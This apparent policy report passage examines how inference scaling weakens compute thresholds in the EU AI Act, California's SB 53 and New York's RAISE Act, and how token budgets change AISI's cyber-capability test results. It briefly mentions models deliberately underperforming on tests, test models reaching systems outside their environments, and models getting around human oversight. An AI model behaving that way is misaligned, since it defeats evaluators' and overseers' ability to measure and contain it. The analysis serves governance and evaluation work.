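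Even so, Erben and colleagues object to counting most synthetic data. A developer can store it and use it to train many different models, so they see it as closer to a collection of human writing, which adds nothing to a model's compute total. It is also hard to audit, because nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. The creators of one dataset, UltraFeedback, used 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. Two datasets of the same size may also have taken very different amounts of compute, depending on how many samples their creators rejected. Erben and colleagues would count only data that depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. They acknowledge that the recital suggests counting synthetic data more broadly.

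Developers who generate a lot of private data have a commercial reason to support exempting it from the compute count. But the compute used to generate data is hard to audit mainly when the data comes from someone else's model. A company that generates its own data knows how many chips it used and for how long. Exempting that data would also let a laboratory use a lot of compute on inference, train on the results and report only the training compute.

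The exception for distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5×10^25 FLOP, spends 2×10^24 generating answers with it, and spends 5×10^24 training a smaller model on those answers. The smaller model's total is 7×10^24, which is below the line, although much of its ability came from a model well above it. If the large model is on sale in Europe, the Commission should already know about it. This is less certain if the company keeps the large model internal, although Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover some internal models too.

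### Where inference at deployment comes in

Inference at deployment does not count toward the total. Erben and colleagues consider this reasonable because a model's users, rather than its developer, decide how to run it. Their argument fits the techniques of 2023 better than reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1 to use long chains of reasoning and runs it for its customers. A simpler explanation for the exclusion is that the recital covers only what happens before deployment.

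Inference matters at a later stage, when developers evaluate their models. They can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the Act's duties. Ord writes that the Code requires developers to account for inference. The threshold determines who has to evaluate a model and doesn't count inference at deployment, while the Code covers how to do the evaluation. A company with a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP should therefore find out what the model can do when someone pays for much longer reasoning. If the model was trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, the company has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model, even if customers run it for 100 times as long.

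The Code also has limited legal force. Under the Act, a developer that meets a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally adopted, is presumed to comply. Following the Code gives no such presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service in October 2026. By then the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

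### DeepSeek-R1, a third of the way to the line

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Estimates put its training compute at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, yet the model matched the scores that OpenAI had reported for o1. If those estimates are right, a model can have such abilities while falling well below the threshold.

R1's training compute was below the Act's 10^25 FLOP line by a factor of 2.9. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 14 to 25 times as much inference to perform equally well. At that rate, a model with R1's training compute would need 3.4 to 4.3 times as many tokens to match a similar model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP. That is a modest increase, smaller than the one from making six attempts at each puzzle, as o3 did in its cheaper ARC-AGI run.

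This calculation compares R1 with the legal threshold, not with o1, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. Both models write long chains of reasoning, so R1 may have matched o1 without using any more inference. Erben and colleagues cite R1 as an example of better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less training each year. Better algorithms are probably the main reason R1 did so well with training compute below the threshold. Inference is a further problem for the threshold, because users can run a model for longer and add to whatever ability the developer has already achieved.

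R1 also gives some reason to think that the threshold will cover similar models in future. DeepSeek used about 20% of the model's compute for post-training, or 7×10^23 FLOP if the total was 3.5×10^24. Ten times as much post-training would have raised the total to 9.8×10^24, just under the threshold. At the growth rate that Epoch AI used in 2025, that increase would take four months. The Commission also treats everything a company does to its model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later rounds of training add to the total.

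### Relative and absolute thresholds

Whether R1 undermines the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A relative threshold identifies the most capable current models so that regulators can examine them closely. An absolute threshold should catch every model above a fixed level of danger, such as every model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

Inference scaling weakens a relative threshold only slightly as long as the models with the most training also benefit from it. If every developer uses ten times as much inference, all the scores rise and the order changes little. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this: models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. A less-trained model could still overtake its rivals if its developer ran it for much longer, but the rivals' developers could do the same.

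R1 is still an awkward case. When it came out, o1 was among the most capable publicly available models, so a model that equalled it would seem to have high-impact capabilities under the Act's own definition. The Act's duties did not yet apply, but if they had, the line would have excluded the kind of model it is meant to cover. One such miss doesn't make a relative threshold useless, particularly as OpenAI had already demonstrated o3 and the Act lets the Commission designate a model like R1. But the Commission has to be able to make that power work in practice.

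Inference scaling weakens an absolute threshold much more. Suppose that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do something dangerous with an ordinary amount of inference, and that a criminal group will pay for 100 times as much. At Ruiloba Portilla's rates, the extra inference replaces 27 to 53 times the training, so a model trained with only 2×10^23 to 4×10^23 FLOP would be enough. To catch that model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold almost to 10^23 FLOP, where it begins to treat models as general-purpose. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because it extends the exchange rate to 100 times the inference, and gains from inference level off, perhaps sooner on the hardest tasks. But better algorithms also reduce the required training compute each year.

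The Act mixes the two purposes. Its definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, and the European Commission expects the level to rise as models improve. But the threshold is a fixed number, and a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do so after a better one is released. While the threshold stays at 10^25, the upper tier covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced, but leaves out some efficient and capable ones.

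### The case for keeping a compute line

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only for the relative purpose, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Like earlier advocates of compute thresholds, they value compute as a measure because it is available before the model exists and spares small companies. They add that outsiders can check the figure without learning the developer's technical secrets. They accept that the link between compute and ability has weakened, but think every alternative is worse.

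Regulators could instead set the threshold at a benchmark score. A score measures ability more directly than training compute does, but it is available only after the model exists, and it changes with the wording of the questions. A developer can also make a model do badly on purpose. Inference scaling would complicate this threshold too, because the score depends on how many tokens the model may use in the test, and someone would have to set that limit. A threshold based on the cost of training avoids the need for a token limit, but it would need regular adjustment because computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. Regulators would also have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count as training costs.

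The paper recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Its forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but even the lowest figure is above the 10 to 20 models the paper recommends examining. The paper also describes a rule that would keep the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be about 5×10^25.

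Raising the line makes sense for a relative threshold and for an office with 36 evaluators. It would also leave a model like R1 below the line by a factor of 29 instead of 2.9, so the Commission would depend even more on its power to designate models. Erben and colleagues argue that this power lets the Commission deal with dangerous smaller models without lowering the threshold for everyone. Their argument is persuasive if the Commission finds such models quickly, but the developers have no duty to report them.

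Inference scaling also weakens one of the proposed checks for under-reported training compute, which is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for the amount its developer declared. A high score can now also mean that the developer let the model reason for longer, so an investigator would need to know how many tokens the model used to get each score before drawing any conclusion.

They write that compute thresholds would fail completely if companies kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's 18 months of progress on top of GPT-4o looks much like it, but a model that has already passed 10^25 FLOP stays above the threshold however its developer improves it. The threshold is more likely to fail when a company starts with a base model well below it, as DeepSeek did, and improves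 the model with methods that add little to its total training compute.

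## California's SB 53: a rule that also looks at the company's size

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

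### A test of the model and a test of the company

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

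Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments with each release. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons, committing serious crimes without human supervision or escaping control.

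The state can fine only large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. A company with $2 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $60 million under the EU's 3% rule.

The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a compute threshold partly protects them by itself, but that protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, a problem the revenue test does not have. A developer has to meet both tests to be in the upper tier, so the revenue test can only remove companies from it. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if all its models stay below 10^26 FLOP.

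### Later training and internal use

The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer later makes. If a company pre-trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and later adds 5×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the later training brings the total to 1.1×10^26, which is above the threshold. The rule probably also covers much of the inference used during training, since reinforcement learning depends on it.

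SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, whereas the European Commission tells developers which kinds to count. A company that runs an old model at great expense to write training data for a new one could argue that this computation was not part of the new model's training run. A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and trains it a little further seems to fall outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

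SB 53 covers the period before a model's release more than most rules do. In its framework, a large frontier developer must explain how it reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, protects unreleased weights from theft, and would deal with a model that gets around human oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't request these summaries.

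These duties apply no matter how many tokens the company's own staff use, so they are well suited to a period when laboratories run models at length for their own research. They could also give the state some warning before a product exists. But the company writes the assessments itself, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Whether or not the case is based on SB 53, it concerns development and testing, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover.

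### New York's version and the threat from Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The final law instead uses California's definition of a frontier model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the same $500 million revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

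Dropping the cost test matters for inference scaling because a developer that shifts spending from training to running its model can fall below both a compute threshold and a training-cost threshold. That shift at least leaves its revenue unchanged.

New York and California differ in who can adapt the rules. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

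SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal law could still override, or pre-empt, both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can pre-empt one. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

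Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override some state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That seems to include both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither had become law by early December 2026. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

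### Regulating the company

A few months before SB 53 passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a company-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They argued that whether a developer is regulated should depend mainly on its own characteristics, such as its spending, and that its duties should cover its risky activities as a whole. Their sample text applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

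Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because it keeps changing its models and how it runs them. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. But they supervise the bank itself, since its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Some of the risks from AI developers, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a secret training method, also don't come from any one model.

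Inference scaling was one of their main reasons for rejecting compute thresholds. They pointed to o1-mini, a small version of o1 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also doubted that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

Another reason was that training compute is hard to define, and each state could define it differently. States could disagree about whether to include failed runs, or computation used by a model that keeps learning after release. They could also disagree about whether a successor trained with less compute should count as above the threshold if a model above it did most of the research behind that successor.

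Part of their criticism doesn't apply to SB 53. They use "training compute" to mean only the computation before reinforcement learning, and object that a threshold based on it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. Their objection about inference at deployment does apply, because SB 53 doesn't count that compute.

A spending test avoids most of these questions. If a company with a $3 billion research budget moves $1 billion from pre-training to running models that produce data and feedback, its training compute under the law could go up or down, depending on what counts, but its research spending is still $3 billion.

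The test still depends partly on where compute goes, because serving customers is not R&D. A company that did little research and spent heavily on running a modest model for its users could stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that lawmakers could use total spending on compute instead. That would include inference at deployment, though lawmakers would have to exclude companies that only run other people's models. The largest developers would meet either test. Anthropic, for example, used about $6 billion of compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026.

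Regulating the company also makes it easier to write disclosure rules. SB 53 requires a release report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Letting an existing model reason for 100 times as long may change what it can do without changing its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models or systems. A company that discovered a dangerous ability by running an old model for longer would then have to report it, whether or not the model counted as new.

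### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three hypothetical companies. Alder has trained a large model and runs it normally. Birch and Cedar have each trained a smaller model and let it use 15 times as many tokens on each task. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates, their models would need 9 to 14 times as many tokens to match Alder's, so all three should perform about equally well on tests like his, provided the gains from extra tokens don't level off first.

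| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Annual AI research spending | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $60 million |
| Training compute | 2×10^26 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per task | Normal | 15 times as many | 15 times as many |
| Duties under SB 53 | All, including the framework and internal-use summaries | None | None |
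| Duties under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Those for large frontier developers | None | None |
| $1 billion research-spending rule | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

SB 53 treats Birch like Cedar, although Birch is as rich as Alder and its model can do roughly the same work as Alder's. The spending rule would treat Birch like Alder, and lawmakers would choose the duties for both, which could range from publishing information to having government inspectors on site. All three models are above the EU's 10^25 line, so the Commission would presume they belong in the upper tier if the companies sold them in Europe.

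Suppose Birch then trains a second model with 2×10^26 FLOP. This makes it a large frontier developer, but its framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports only have to cover the second model. Birch can keep running the smaller model with large amounts of inference compute without including it. The protections for employees are broader and also cover warnings about catastrophic risks from the company's other general-purpose models. SB 53 uses revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties, but most of those duties still concern particular models.

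### What a company's size leaves out

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A retailer's income from groceries counts towards the $500 million threshold. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue. If that laboratory trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not need a framework, internal-use summaries or a release report. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for not doing so.

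This is a serious weakness in a law that otherwise deals with internal use, and a test based on research spending would fix it. Revenue does have the practical advantages that companies already report it and that it gives some idea of who can afford to comply. But it can lag behind a fast-growing company by up to a year, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's test includes planned spending. A company might try to avoid either test by splitting itself up. SB 53 guards against this by including affiliates' revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious when so few companies are at the frontier.

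Cedar is a harder problem. It can't afford to run its model for millions of people at 15 times the normal length, but someone trying to make a weapon may need help with only a few tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. California's legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require another law.

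Entity-based regulation is still useful if the richest companies usually discover dangerous abilities first, because governments then have time to prepare before companies like Cedar catch up. Inference scaling could shorten that time, since a smaller company can match a richer one on a few tasks by running its model for longer.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This could in principle include both Birch and Cedar. But it would have the same problem as a benchmark threshold, because Cedar's model might meet the definition with 15 times the usual number of tokens but not with the usual number.

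### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) applies to named companies, regardless of their training compute or revenue. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Companies that didn't sign have made no promises under it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. They should also prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems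 outside the test environment, so this part of the Accord concerns running models inside the laboratory as well as selling them.

The Accord goes further on outside audits than SB 53, which only requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

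The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published the first ones on 3 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

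California's SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable, because it lets the Attorney General seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to follow its own published framework. If a signatory wrote its audit commitment into that framework, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it broke the commitment.

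## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: results that depend on the token budget

Anyone who tests an AI model has to decide how much inference compute it may use. In experiments that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2026, models failed some computer security tasks with a small token budget and solved them with a larger one.

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities before release to help them decide what safeguards a model needs and who should have access to it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened safeguards. An early assessment had suggested that the model might reach a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. AISI tests models so that the British government can prepare for them. If a test underestimates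 a model's capabilities, the developer may release it with too little protection.

Testers cap the tokens, steps, time or money an agent may use, because an agent that hasn't solved a task can keep trying indefinitely. The cap also keeps costs down and lets testers compare models on equal terms. Until recently the exact limit made little difference. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, agents lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly made their failed attempts longer.

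### The study with Irregular

AISI ran that study with Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the AI agents a tool that condensed their earlier work, and Irregular did something similar.

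The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings.

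An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The cost is low partly because the token count includes what the agent reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work before each step. Running many tasks several times each raises the total, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks would still cost only about $3,600 at the average price, which a government or a large developer can easily afford.

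Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That is a good way to find the cheapest use of a model, but the success rate may still rise with larger budgets, and an attacker with one valuable target may not care about the average cost.

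The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI could not separate the models' contribution from that of the software that ran them as agents. AISI also noted that METR's results suggested some software engineering tasks might not show the same gains.

### The same tasks at every budget

AISI's researchers tested this more widely in a second study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models came from three successive generations, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used AISI's existing results on 71 short cyber tasks and one long cyber exercise, from a partly different set of models.

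Each model made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The researchers set a large token limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. One set of runs therefore gives a score for every budget up to the limit, with the same models and tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's curves, by contrast, mostly joined the results of different models.

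Cutting a long run short may underestimate what an agent could do with a small budget, because an agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. METR points out this weakness of the method in general terms and says it is unclear how large the effect is.

On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at their limit with those at the budget testers normally use:

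| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
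| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budget was already large. AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

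The clearest exception is HealthBench, where using over 600 times as many tokens barely improved performance. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the grading may have hidden some improvement.

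The scores also depended on how the researchers counted repeated answers. A model could submit many answers within one attempt, and the researchers credited its best one, even in conditions where it wasn't told which answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Crediting the best answer suits tasks where success is obvious, such as getting a program to run, but it overstates how useful a model would be to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

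Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined whether this was because they solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently, or used fewer tokens on tasks they could already solve. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks examined and were more consistent on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Using fewer tokens for the same work therefore explains only part of the improvement. Ruiloba Portilla had found no consistent rise in the benefit of extra tokens, but his data came mostly from exam-style questions.

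This progress was uneven, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Newer models also gained less from splitting a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts, apparently because they could do more with one long attempt.

More tokens don't necessarily make up for a weaker model either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and used roughly a tenth as many tokens as agents based on DeepSeek's models. The test compared different models, so this result doesn't contradict AISI's finding that a given model often does better with more compute.

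### How the budget changes a time horizon

AISI often summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 80%. The length is the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are similar to AISI's.

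To estimate a horizon, AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one somewhat weaker model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. In both cases, with 20 times the tokens, the model could complete tasks six or seven times as long.

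A fixed budget has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. An agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person does in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, although individual tasks vary a lot.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour of expert work. With 2.5 million tokens, it can finish a two-hour task but runs out partway through an eight-hour one. The tester records a failure on the longer task even if the agent was making good progress. With 10 million tokens, it can finish both, but not a 20-hour task.

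The Last Ones, an AISI test, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defences, and the agent starts with access to it. No model completed the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A tester who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that neither model could complete the exercise.

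The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It later found that the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months on the less steep trend, they would double every 2.9 months on the steeper one. They would then grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold, which matters to a government deciding how quickly to strengthen its defences.

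AISI's figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had said earlier that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate horizons. It therefore kept the limit for comparing models over time, while acknowledging that this leads it to underestimate what they can do.

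The newest models also complicate the explanation. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the same budget, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Human completion time is therefore only a rough guide to how many tokens a model needs, and a token limit that keeps one generation of models from solving a task may have little effect on the next generation.

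### When a cleared model gets a larger budget

Suppose a developer tests a model with 2 million tokens per task, finds that it succeeds 5% of the time and releases it without special safeguards. A customer who allows 50 million tokens might see it succeed 30% of the time, as in AISI's example. The weights haven't changed, so there is no new model to prompt another test.

The larger budget costs about $10 per attempt, which many people could afford, and prices are falling. Anthropic's Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later version at a further 20% less. Anthropic offers that model only to vetted organisations, so price isn't the only barrier, but a small criminal group may eventually be able to afford a budget that only a government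 would pay for when a model is released.

Even a test at 50 million tokens can understate what a model can do. The latest models AISI tested scored higher still with more than 100 million. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. Tillman expects compute extrapolation, where a model keeps improving beyond the lengths used in its training, to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

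Low budgets are still worth testing. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do with a model, while tests at low budgets show what almost anyone could do. A model that is dangerous with $1 of compute is a more urgent problem than one that needs $10,000.

### Noam Brown's proposal

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, wants developers to stop describing a model with a single score. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, he proposed publishing curves of performance against compute instead. He also wants companies to update their safety frameworks to cover realistic uses that involve a lot of compute. AISI calls these graphs capability curves and also recommends publishing them.

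If a model's score has levelled off by the end of the test, a larger token budget probably won't raise it much, at least with the same methods. If the score is still rising, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", large enough to show whether more compute would let a model solve harder tasks.

Curves would also make comparisons with people fairer. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning research. People with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long. METR suggests comparing an agent and a person at equal cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money.

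Some realistic budgets will be too expensive to test, so a developer following Brown's proposal would have to extend the curve beyond the budgets it measured. The simplest method assumes that each doubling of the budget keeps adding the same number of percentage points, which is 5.4 in AISI's example. Going from 50 million tokens to 1 billion takes about 4.3 more doublings, so the success rate would rise from 30% to about 53%.

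This calculation assumes that the same pattern continues, but the model might plateau or start solving a kind of task it had never solved before. There were no full completions of The Last Ones below 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only full completions up to that point would have had nothing to project from. Counting how many of the 32 steps each model finished would at least have shown some progress.

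The results of repeated attempts are also hard to project because they depend on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Twenty-five attempts with 2 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt with 50 million. If every attempt at every task has an independent 5% chance of success, 25 attempts at each task will solve about 72% of tasks. But a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others also averages 5%, and it will still solve only 5% of tasks after 25 attempts at each.

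With a few attempts per task, a tester can distinguish these two extreme cases, but many less extreme cases would look the same. If a model fails a task 16 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt might be zero, or it might be one in 100, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding more tasks does not, in general, remove this uncertainty. The tester has to make more attempts at each task or assume something about how difficult the tasks are.

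In public data with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, using only 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. A large factor doesn't always matter, since failure rates of 0.001% and 1% both mean that the model solves nearly everything. A few more attempts can also shrink the uncertainty quickly. For two models on competition mathematics, it fell from factors of 183 and about 2,600 with 16 attempts per problem to roughly 3% with 64.

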